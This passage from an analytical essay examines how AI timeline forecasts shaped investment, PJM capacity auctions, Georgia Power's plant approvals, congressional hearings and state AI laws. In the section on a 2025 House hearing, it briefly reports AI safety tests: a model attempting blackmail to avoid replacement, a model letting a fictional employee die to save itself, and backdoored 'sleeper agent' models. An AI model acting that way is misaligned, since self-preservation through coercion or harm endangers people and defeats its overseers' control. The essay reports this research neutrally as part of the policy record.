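Aschenbrenner invests based on a forecast he wrote, Cotra worked for the foundation that used her model, and Masayoshi Son makes his own predictions. In each case, a belief that AI would matter enormously could have led to both the forecast and the spending. People who already hold a view are the most likely to publish or commission a forecast that supports it, and because of this selection effect, their spending will match their forecasts even if the forecasts have no influence.

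Similarly, most of the organisations that *Powerful Predictions* lists as connecting forecasts with policy produce forecasts themselves. These include Epoch AI, the think tank RAND, and Convergence Analysis, a research group that also advises the investment firm Lionheart Ventures. They are poor evidence of how forecasts affect people who were not already interested.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a more informative case because it changed course. The charity had spent years on the technical problem of controlling advanced AI, but switched to policy and public communication in 2023. By its own account, it did so because it thought AI was coming too soon for its research to succeed. However, the decision was about how to use an existing budget, and its purpose was to get governments to stop dangerous AI projects.

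### The sums against the whole boom

The table compares three of these investments with the capital expenditure of the five largest data-centre builders.

| Investment | Sum | Share of the five companies' spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first two rounds, 2021–22 | $704 million | 0.5% of the 2022 total |
| Situational Awareness's starting capital, 2024 | $225 million | 0.1% of the 2024 total |
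| SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, 2025 | $30 billion | 8% of the 2025 total |

Only SoftBank's money is large by comparison. It also overlaps with the companies' spending, because OpenAI is one of their customers.

These percentages can understate the effect of small early investments. Aschenbrenner's November letter put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion in October 2026, and the company is one of the customers Amazon is building for. A few people's expectations about AI led to a good deal of construction if Anthropic could not have existed without the $704 million, but they mainly determined who got rich if other investors would have stepped in.

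## Electricity forecasts that enter planning rules

A grid operator has less freedom to ignore a load forecast than Aschenbrenner's clients had to ignore his, because planning rules turn expected demand into purchases of power. The rules are public, so an analyst can remove data centres from the forecast, apply the rules again and see what changes. This makes the effect of load forecasts easier to calculate than that of any other kind of forecast in the AI boom.

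The electricity demand forecasts that enter planning rules rest only partly on expectations about what AI will be able to do. Utilities start from connection requests, contracts and construction schedules. Technology companies' building plans, and any beliefs about AI behind them, affect the forecast through those requests. Charles River Associates' *Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology* (2026) describes an independent forecast for the eastern United States that combines an assessment of individual projects with estimates of AI growth, chip supply and scarce materials.

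### From a forecast to a bill

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, to buy capacity, which is a commitment to be available when the grid needs power. An auction turns a forecast into a cost in five steps:

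1. Load forecast: every July PJM asks utilities about large new customers, and it publishes its forecast the following January, according to Mooney (2025), in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*. It estimates ordinary demand from measures such as local industrial activity and adds the data centres separately.
2. Requirement: PJM adds a reserve to the forecast peak, large enough that shortages should happen only once in ten years. For the year from June 2027, the target reserve was 20%.
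3. Demand curve: PJM fixes in advance what it will pay for each possible amount of capacity. It pays more if offers fall short of the requirement and less if they exceed it. A higher forecast moves the whole curve towards larger amounts.
4. Clearing price: PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until the next offer costs more than the curve allows. Every successful seller receives the same price.
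5. Bill: electricity suppliers pay for the capacity and recover the cost from their customers.

In the auction for the year from June 2028, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day, or $16.4 billion for the year. PJM (2026) notes that customers do not pay exactly this amount, because some suppliers own power plants or have private contracts and so avoid the auction price. But a higher total can still raise household bills. Utility Dive reported that when the total rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in the July 2024 auction, the utility FirstEnergy told federal regulators that its customers' bills would rise by 11 to 20%.

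A simplified auction shows why the price responds so strongly. Suppose PJM forecasts a peak of 100 gigawatts (GW) and wants a 20% reserve, so it requires 120 GW. It will pay $200 per megawatt per day for exactly that amount, $20 less for each extra gigawatt and $20 more for each missing one. Power plants offer the first 120 GW at any price, and the price must rise by $30 to attract each gigawatt after that. If x is the number of gigawatts PJM buys above 120, then

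200 − 20x = 30x

so x = 4 and the price is 30 × 4 = $120.

Now add 5 GW of data centres to the forecast. With the reserve, the requirement rises by 6 GW, and

200 − 20(x − 6) = 30x

so x = 6.4 and the price is $192. A 5% higher forecast has raised the price by 60%. The yearly cost goes up from $5.4 billion to $8.9 billion, but only about $170 million of the increase buys extra capacity. The rest is a higher price for the 124 GW that customers would have paid for anyway.

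### The auctions without data centres

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has recalculated each auction without the data centres. The table uses its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) and *Market Monitor Report* (2026), and the figures for the first auction come from RTO Insider, a trade publication. "Existing" load is the load already included in PJM's records of past demand.

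| Year of supply | Total charges | Due to data centres | Existing load | Forecast additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) | 3.3 GW | 4.7 GW |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) | 4.1 GW | 7.9 GW |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | 4.1 GW | 13.0 GW |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | 5.0 GW | 16.4 GW |

Data centres therefore account for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges over four auctions.

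Most of the charges attributed to data centres come from facilities that did not exist when PJM made the forecast. Utility Dive reported the monitor's estimate that data centres were responsible for $23.1 billion of the charges in the first three auctions, including $21.3 billion from forecast additions. In the auction for 2027/28, forecast additions accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres.

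The $1.8 billion difference is the saving from removing existing data centres after the forecast additions have already been removed. Capacity would be more plentiful at that point and the price would have less far to fall, so the figure is not a fair measure of what existing data centres cost other customers. In a tight market, the last few gigawatts of demand raise the price most, so the split between existing and forecast data centres depends on which the analyst removes first.

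In the table, the effect seems to shrink while the data-centre load in the forecast nearly triples. A price cap explains much of the apparent decline. After Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained about rising prices, PJM agreed to a maximum and a minimum price, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved in 2025. Without the cap, the 2028/29 auction would have ended at $554.72 instead of $325, and charges would have been about $29.7 billion, according to Power Magazine.

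Once the price reaches the cap, a higher forecast increases the shortage but no longer raises bills through the auction. PJM bought 6.5 GW less than it required for 2027/28. Cutting a gigawatt or two of doubtful projects from the forecast for that year would probably have saved customers nothing, because PJM would still have been short of capacity and the price would have stayed at the cap.

The recalculations are good estimates of how the price would have changed if demand had been different and the power plants' offers had stayed the same. But if PJM had been forecasting lower demand for several years, some owners might have closed old plants, which would have pushed the price back up. Monitoring Analytics is also promoting a policy under which data centres would bring their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

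In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, blame PJM instead. They estimate that errors in PJM's own model of the grid cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This contradicts the monitor's result less than it seems to. In the simplified auction, the slope of PJM's demand curve helped turn 5% more demand into a 60% higher price. The data-centre forecast and the auction's design can each be necessary for the same increase, in which case the two estimates overlap and adding them would count some costs twice.

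The forecast had a large effect on the cost of capacity, but capacity is only part of the cost of electricity. An August edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) put the total wholesale cost at $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, up from $79.57 a year earlier. Data centres' effect on the capacity auctions accounted for $10.48, or 9% of the total. Most of the increase came from the price of the energy itself, which rose partly because gas cost more and a January storm strained the transmission lines.

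### Georgia Power's new plants

Georgia Power, a monopoly utility outside PJM, seeks approval for power plants from the state's Public Service Commission instead of depending on an auction. It gives the commission a load forecast and a list of the plants needed to meet that load. The commission's elected members approve or reject the plants, and customers pay for those they approve.

In 2022 Georgia Power expected its winter peak to grow by less than 400 megawatts by the winter of 2030/31. In October 2023 it raised that figure to about 6,600 megawatts, mainly because of data centres, and asked the Georgia Public Service Commission for more capacity without waiting for its next regular plan. In April 2024 the commission let it build new gas turbines and buy power from other companies. By January 2025 the forecast had reached about 8,200 megawatts. In December 2025 the commission approved almost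 10,000 megawatts of further capacity, much of it from gas plants and batteries.

The forecast clearly changed these decisions. Growth of 400 megawatts would not have required thousands of megawatts of new capacity, and Georgia Power had to show that the capacity was needed before it could charge customers for it. It could not have shown this by citing general excitement about AI.

The commission's staff at first advised approving only part of the final request, because other customers might have to pay for plants that data centres did not use. They then reached a settlement with Georgia Power, which promised that revenue from large customers would reduce pressure on household bills. Environmental and consumer groups argued that many of the expected data centres would never arrive. Georgia Power's model groups large customers by type and uses past experience to estimate how likely each project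 is to go ahead, rather than adding up every request. But few utilities have experience of a boom like this one, so those probabilities are doubtful.

A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, which gives it a reason to prefer a high forecast. PJM owns no power plants, so it does not have that incentive, but it depends on information from utilities that may earn money by building transmission lines for the data centres in the forecast.

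### Duplicate requests and lower forecasts

A developer can ask several utilities to connect the same planned data centre, then build wherever power becomes available first. If each utility includes the project in its forecast, planners will buy power for several data centres when only one will be built. Other developers ask for a connection before they have a tenant or the money to build, because a place in the queue is valuable.

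The *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), by the consultancy Grid Strategies, added up the five-year forecasts that American grid planners had given FERC. In 2022 the planners expected the national summer peak to grow by 24 GW over the next five years. In 2025 they expected it to grow by 166 GW, of which roughly 90 GW was for data centres. Grid Strategies concluded that utilities needed to better account for how likely a project was to be completed, how much power it would use and when.

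In the autumn of 2025, utilities in PJM asked for forecast adjustments that would add 32 GW by 2028, compared with 19 GW in the previous January's forecast. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents household customers, called the requests "gargantuan" and warned that they would cost PJM's customers billions of dollars. *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described some of the forecast demand as defying logic.

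PJM responded by checking requests more strictly. In October 2025, its staff proposed that utilities ask developers about duplicate projects and that state regulators review large additions before PJM included them, according to Utility Dive. They also suggested that large customers put up money as security. PJM's January 2026 forecast was about 3% lower in the near term but about 8% higher for 2040, according to S&P Global (2026), a market research company. In S&P Global's model, the higher demand in 2040 added $104 per megawatt per day to the capacity price.

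PJM cut its near-term forecast within weeks of the AI Futures Project moving its dates later. Before publishing the forecast, PJM had said that a reduction would come partly from stricter checks on large projects, which had nothing to do with how soon AI could automate research. The cut therefore does not necessarily mean that grid planners had lost some confidence in AI.

The dispute continued after the cut. The 2028/29 auction used the new forecast but still included 16.4 GW of data centres that were not in the historical record. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed the data centres (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten grid reliability.

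The International Energy Agency, an organisation of mostly rich energy-importing countries, likewise expects some projects to fail. In November 2026 it projected that data centres worldwide would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. It also said that plans for data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeded what the local grids could support, and that companies would not build all of them. Electricity use could therefore grow as quickly as the agency forecasts even if many of the data centres that have requested grid connections are never built.

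### What federal regulators did with the forecasts

Forecast demand has also become an argument for new federal rules. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for a special purchase of new capacity for data centres, on 15-year contracts, and for two more years of the price cap. PJM's board decided to start that purchase. According to PJM (2026), the board also decided to offer faster connections to data centres that bring their own power plants, and to cut off other data centres first when electricity runs short.

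PJM then took its purchase plan to FERC and supported it with a forecast that data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). A forecast that far ahead is much less certain than one for 2028, but PJM could hardly justify 15-year contracts with a shorter one. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought FERC's response would affect utilities' investment and the timing of data centres (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

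The earlier price cap was a reaction to the cost of the auctions more than to any date in a forecast. But forecast data centres had caused much of that cost, so the cap is an indirect effect of the forecast. State legislators in the PJM Legislators Collaborative want to go further, and asked PJM to leave new data centres out of the demand curve until they bring new supply. That would stop forecast data centres from raising everyone else's price at all.

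### Power that attracts data centres, and prices that turn people against them

A load forecast could fulfil itself if utilities build power plants because they expect data centres, and the data centres then come because power is available. This is most likely to happen in Georgia. Developers are short of sites with electricity, and a utility with new plants has a strong reason to look for customers. If the companies that first requested power go elsewhere, others may take their place, and total demand would then match the forecast even though the forecasters were wrong about which projects would be built.

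This effect would be weaker than it looks if the data centres would otherwise have gone to Texas or Ohio. The forecast would then have determined where companies built, and perhaps when, without adding to the national total. To find out, researchers would need to compare developers' decisions in states that approved new power plants early with those in similar states that did not. Georgia's approvals are too recent for that comparison.

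The mechanism has worked poorly in PJM so far. High prices are supposed to persuade companies to build power plants, but the 2027/28 auction attracted only 774 megawatts from new plants and improvements to old ones. The forecast peak had risen by 5,250 megawatts, 5,100 of them for data centres, according to Calpine Solutions' *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). One reason is that the auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a power plant must earn money for decades. PJM itself has said that this arrangement cannot secure enough supply, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The forecast led to billions of dollars in payments, mostly to existing power plants, but to little of the new electricity that the data centres would need.

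High capacity prices are unlikely to deter data centres. At $325 per megawatt per day, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year, or about 1% of the Wachters' figure for building a gigawatt of data centres. Households are less able to afford higher prices, and they can vote. In November 2025, Georgians angry about electricity bills voted out two of their utility commissioners, though the old commission approved the new plants before the winners took office.

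Local opposition is a more serious obstacle. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS reported in 2026 that opposition was growing across the country and that developers had cancelled some major projects, according to Utility Dive. It warned that new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums could make the expansion of AI capacity less certain. Some of this opposition is about noise, water or land, and would exist even without published load forecasts.

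A forecast would be self-defeating if a county refused to permit a data centre because an auction had raised its residents' bills. Cancelling a duplicate request does not make a forecast self-defeating. PJM's bills and the cancelled projects make such refusals plausible, but we cannot tell from the cancellations alone how many had this cause.

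## Forecasts in hearings and legislation

PJM's rules turn a higher load forecast into a higher price whether or not anyone believes the forecast. Legislatures have no such formula, so members of Congress can hear a forecast, repeat it to a colleague and still vote as they intended. A citation counts as a mention. A forecast sets the agenda if it leads to a hearing, question or draft bill that would not otherwise have existed, and it affects the outcome only if it changes the wording of a law or somebody's vote.

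Mentions are easy to find, because Congress publishes its hearings, and witnesses usually attach their predictions to a request.

### Predictions at a House hearing

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party questioned three witnesses about AI: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who ran its policy team; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who headed a defence think tank. The table lists the main predictions in the hearing transcript (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025) and in Clark's written statement (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025).

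| Prediction | Who made it | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 | Clark | Controls on chip exports, government testing of AI models, more use of AI by federal agencies |
| "Truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026 | Clark | A federal law on AI companies' transparency and security |
| Very powerful systems in "single-digit years" | Clark | Letting states regulate AI if Congress does not |
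| Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 (repeated) | Clark | Agreed national security tests within a year |
| The AI industry needs 50 gigawatts of power by 2027 | Clark | More power plants |
| Superintelligence possible in the next several years | Beall | A secret government testing programme, narrow talks with China |
| AI will soon do its own research and development | Representative Nathaniel Moran | A question about where to draw a "red line" for China |

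Clark was the only person at the hearing to give calendar dates for the arrival of powerful AI. Nobody mentioned AI 2027, METR, Metaculus or Epoch AI. The forecast Congress heard came from a company with products to sell to the government and Chinese competitors. These interests do not make the forecast insincere, as Dario Amodei had been saying much the same in public since 2024.

Most of Clark's requests did not depend on the exact date. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2032 could also want export controls and a better-funded testing office. Mahnken, who thought it difficult or even impossible to predict how AI would develop, also wanted to slow China down and speed up American adoption. The date mattered most when Representative Ro Khanna asked how soon the government would need agreed tests. Clark said within a year, because powerful AI would arrive soon after that.

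Clark's sense of urgency varied with the question. When Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they rely on, he replied that society would need to reconsider the matter if powerful systems were built, and that Congress should be ready for that conversation in "3 or 4 years or so", which was a year or two after he had forecast that powerful AI would arrive.

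Clark's forecast of 50 gigawatts also differed slightly between his written statement and his testimony. He wrote that the US government would need to build that much new generating capacity, but at the hearing he described it as what the AI industry needed. Representative Ritchie Torres had just pointed out that the entire country had added a little over 50 gigawatts in 2024. Torres was criticizing the large tax and spending bill then before Congress, which would repeal most tax credits for clean energy, and the forecast suited his argument. Clark would not discuss particular sources of power. Congress passed the bill the following week and phased out most of the credits for wind and solar.

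### Members preferred test results

Committee members were much more willing to bring up experiments. Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, tried to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies publish such findings. Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better". He also asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger phrase changes their behaviour.

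Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described another experiment, in which a model let a fictional employee die to save itself. His staff had also tested Claude and DeepSeek by asking each for a blog post promoting anorexia. Claude refused and DeepSeek wrote one. He then asked Clark to support a bill he was introducing that day to keep Chinese AI models out of federal agencies.

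Clark also cited tests in which Anthropic asked DeepSeek's updated R1 model 24 questions about biological weapons. R1 refused to answer four of them, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. When Anthropic asked R1 to speed up the training of another AI model, it achieved a median improvement of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced engineer. Clark used these results to argue that DeepSeek was about six months behind and that the government should run its own tests.

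A politician can use a test result without believing any timeline. The result concerns an existing product, is short enough to fit on a poster, and points to a problem with a fairly obvious remedy. But the tests were no more neutral than the forecast dates, because Anthropic had designed most of them and one of the products tested was a competitor's.

At the hearing, Krishnamoorthi played a clip from the *Matrix* films of humans fighting a rogue AI army, and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to obey human laws. The discussion also touched on reports that OpenAI's former chief scientist had wanted a bunker before the company released AGI.

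Witnesses and politicians said little about Amodei's well-known recent prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. When Representative Shontel Brown asked which workers were most at risk, Clark said that AI mostly made people more productive for now, with other effects to come. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, complained that Clark answered as though Amodei had never made the prediction. Tokuda did mention it, but slightly inaccurately. She spoke of losing 10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs, whereas Amodei had warned of an unemployment rate of 10 to 20 percent.

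### The vote on state AI laws

The same tax bill contained a provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Clark told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that he could hardly emphasise enough "how short the timeline is to act". He said Congress should keep the option of state rules if there was no federal law. Moulton hoped Clark's comments would inform his colleagues' votes at the end of the week. Six days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

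The sequence of events suggests that the forecast did not decide the outcome. Moulton had made the case for state rules before he called on Clark. The hearing was in the House, but the decisive vote was in the Senate, where the provision was already in trouble. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter published that week, reported that Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had attacked the provision in the Washington Post. On the day of the hearing, several Republican senators reportedly wrote to their leader asking him to drop it. There was also a long argument about whether states that broke the moratorium would lose federal broadband money.

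Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican whose vote mattered in a closely divided House, had argued that Congress should not tie the states' hands because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Clark also wanted to keep state rules available, but he based his argument on a forecast with a specific date.

The positions barely changed afterwards. In June 2026 President Trump urged Congress to pass a law overriding state AI rules. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that Anthropic replied that Congress should do so only as part of a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Clark had said essentially the same thing a year earlier. In between, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again, apparently without affecting either side.

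### How other witnesses used forecasts

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quoted the heads of three AI companies in its *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* in May 2025, seven weeks before Clark's appearance. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, Sam Altman expected AGI during Trump's term, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was three to five years away. The testimony argued that the government should monitor what these companies were building and help protect their secrets, a request that any of the three dates would support.

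When Yusuf Mahmood appeared before the China committee in April 2026, he listed old predictions that had come true rather than offering a date of his own (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). In 2024, *Situational Awareness* had identified security and China as central problems. In 2022, researchers at a small private organisation had extended trends that pointed to soaring demand for energy. The scaling laws of 2020 had shown why large language models would matter. Mahmood argued that officials could have acted years earlier if they had paid attention, so Congress should fund offices to understand where AI was heading.

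One of these offices was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It had received $30 million in total since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, suggested giving it $50 to $100 million a year. Clark had asked for investment in the same office ten months earlier and wanted tests ready within a year. CAISI's staffing did not yet show any sign that his timeline had led Congress to spend more.

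Mahmood lists forecasts that succeeded and leaves out those that failed. The 2022 paper he cites is about the computing power used to train models, so the inference about electricity is partly his own. Most of his testimony rested on things that had already happened. A jury had convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than two thousand pages of AI secrets, and Anthropic had reported that Chinese companies used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. His proposals for a task force against such copying and for security standards at AI companies would make sense without any forecast.

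At the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute mostly avoided prediction. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, relied on trials and labour statistics. An AI assistant had raised the output of customer-support staff by 14%, for example, while surveys of 25,000 Danish workers linked to employment records had found no measurable effect on pay or jobs. He also told senators about a forecast that went badly wrong. Experts in economics and machine learning had expected AI tools to cut the time experienced programmers took over their tasks by 38 or 39%. In the trial, the tools made them 19% slower. (That trial tested 16 programmers with the tools of early 2025, which were well out of date by the time the senators heard about it.)

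Rinehart asked Congress for better data and for "scenario planning", meaning preparation for several possible futures instead of just one. His examples were a slow spread of AI that mostly helps workers, and a sharp squeeze on entry-level jobs. Both are far milder than the scenario in AI 2027. A committee that prepared only for futures like these would still be relying on a forecast that nothing more drastic was likely.

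### The vice president and AI 2027

Vice President Vance, the best-known reader of an AI scenario, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please!). The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed that month in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), so the paper was evidently AI 2027.

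Vance said he was worried, and talked about a world without cybersecurity, in which nobody's bank account was safe, and about AI disrupting communications in space. He did not mention AI taking over AI research, which drives the scenario's plot. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

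Readers disagreed about whether this counted as success. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* called it a complete failure if the aim was to make the White House take a pause seriously, and partly blamed the scenario's thriller-like account of a race with China. On a more generous view, Washington has treated every new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, so it was remarkable for a vice president to discuss a pause at all. Even on that view, the scenario affected what Vance was willing to discuss but did not change his actions.

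The Trump administration's AI policy had taken shape before the AI 2027 scenario appeared in April 2025. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The administration kept to the same direction after April, with an executive order in December 2025 to limit state regulation and Trump's appeal to Congress the following June. This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim that the country built its national policy around the scenario. A milder claim, that a general belief in imminent AGI shaped the policy, is more plausible because that belief was older than AI 2027. But fear of China and dislike of regulation would explain the same policy without that belief.

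Kokotajlo later pushed his median forecast back from 2028 to about 2030. The change was not large, but Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, complained about it in public. Marcus describes him as angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". If that is right, Krishnan had paid some attention to the date, or at least thought that other people had.

There is no sign that Krishnan revised any policy when the date changed. According to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, he was instrumental in writing the December order, which continued a policy of light regulation of AI companies. The postponement probably gave him a new argument for what he already favoured. When the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward again in April 2026, it reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions". There seems to be no record of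 a similar complaint from the White House about that change.

The forecasters have since become more explicit about what they want. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open about their work and spreading control of AI among more companies and countries. If a bill includes those measures, its origin will be much easier to trace than the influence of a story.

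### The reasons written into bills

Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act on the day of the hearing. They based it on allegations about past conduct from the committee's own investigation of DeepSeek. The committee had found that the company was sending Americans' data to China, and in its April 2025 report it also judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully copied the abilities of OpenAI's models.

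The same is true of Moolenaar's Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location so that the government could catch smugglers. Beall supported it with an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in the previous year. Forecasts matter to both bills only indirectly. Nobody would propose them unless they expected AI to be important, but people who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive share that expectation.

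California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals more directly with future systems. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. In its findings, the legislature warns of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but it gives no dates for them and cites no timeline forecast. It refers instead to a group of academics whom Newsom asked for advice after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The group drew on past cases, such as the tobacco industry, and on AI developers' tests of their own models. It argued that lawmakers need not wait for a disaster, because some harms, such as those of a nuclear explosion, can be predicted without being seen first.

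This reasoning is about the future, but it can justify a law without a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. Lobbying probably shaped the details more than any forecast did. Much of the AI industry had fought SB 1047, and the later bill, which Anthropic endorsed, was narrower. New York's RAISE Act adds little independent evidence, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after securing changes that brought it close to the Californian law.

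SB 53's threshold does depend on a trend. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the assumption that more computing power means more danger. If developers find ways to get dangerous abilities from less computing power, the threshold won't cover models that have them. SB 53 therefore requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year.

### Whether timelines reach policy at all

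Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks forecasters have had too little influence. His *Powerless Predictions*, written a month after AI 2027 came out, describes a pipeline that runs from forecasts through political strategy to drafting and lobbying. He argues that too few people work on the middle stage. Many produce detailed timelines and many lobby for AI laws, but hardly anyone works out what the forecasts mean for the lobbying.

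Leicht cites several defeats for AI safety advocates as evidence. In 2023 they did not foresee that commercial interest in AI would turn governments against them, as it did at the Paris summit. They tied themselves to one American party and lost Biden's executive order when the other won. They wrote laws around computing thresholds that were becoming less precise, which contributed to the veto of SB 1047. Leicht says better use of forecasts matters more in AI than elsewhere because politicians have few settled views on it and chances to pass laws come and go quickly. He proposes that each organisation bet on one forecast. For example, a group that expects job losses to come first should build ties with trade unions now and have its bill ready. A group that bets wrong may become irrelevant, but he thinks some other group will have bet correctly.

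The diagnosis fits the hearing reasonably well, since the requests made there would have been much the same under almost any timeline. His examples fit less well, because most were failures to predict politics that better links to METR or Epoch AI would not have prevented. No extrapolation of computing power or task length would have predicted what the French government wanted from a summit. Only the trouble with computing thresholds is clearly something technical forecasters could have warned about.

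Leicht also concedes that the big forecasts succeeded in getting outsiders' attention. Others give this more weight than he does. Transformer wrote that members at the June hearing showed an awareness of AGI that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". The researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of its AI and create a new power that every other country would have to deal with. A politician who asks that has accepted a premise that only specialists held a few years earlier, even if no law follows.

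Forecasts do not fully explain this change. DeepSeek had alarmed Washington in January, and Anthropic had published its blackmail experiment only a month before the hearing. Transformer also described a similar burst of interest in the spring of 2023, which faded. Separating the causes would require counting how often members raised AGI before and after each forecast and each test result, and checking whether they used its particular ideas. Moran's question about AI that does its own research would be a good place to start, because that idea is central to both AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness*, though AI companies also discuss it openly.

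In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its first recommendation. The timing suggests that his forecast may have influenced the commission, but it could have reached the idea independently. In April 2026, Mahmood was still describing the nationalisation of American AI as hypothetical.

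In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose tasks include studying the likely path towards AGI and what it would mean for the armed forces. The act requires the Pentagon to produce its own forecasts and does not adopt anyone else's date for AGI.

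## Forecasts in national strategies and regulation

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU's next long-term budget that when officials negotiated the current one, they had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). Critics had good reason to ask where the new date came from, because the Commission drafts the EU's budget and proposes its laws.

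### The sources behind the date

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, formally requested the evidence, and the Commission answered about three months later. According to *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an article on the Italian news site L'Indipendente, the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 fits von der Leyen's date well.

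In November, scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. It had 73 signatures by the first day (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025) and more than 200 within a week. The scientists traced her claim to statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman, which they dismissed as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology" (letter reproduced in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They were right that these three executives had a financial interest, but the Commission had also cited Bengio, whom that passage left out. He has no chips or subscriptions to sell and is best known for warning that AI is dangerous.

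The Commission's list may not show what von der Leyen's speechwriters had read before she spoke in May. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reported that at least one link in the reply had come from ChatGPT, so an official may have used the chatbot to find support for the sentence months after she spoke.

According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This is a much weaker claim than von der Leyen's.

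### Whether any money depended on it

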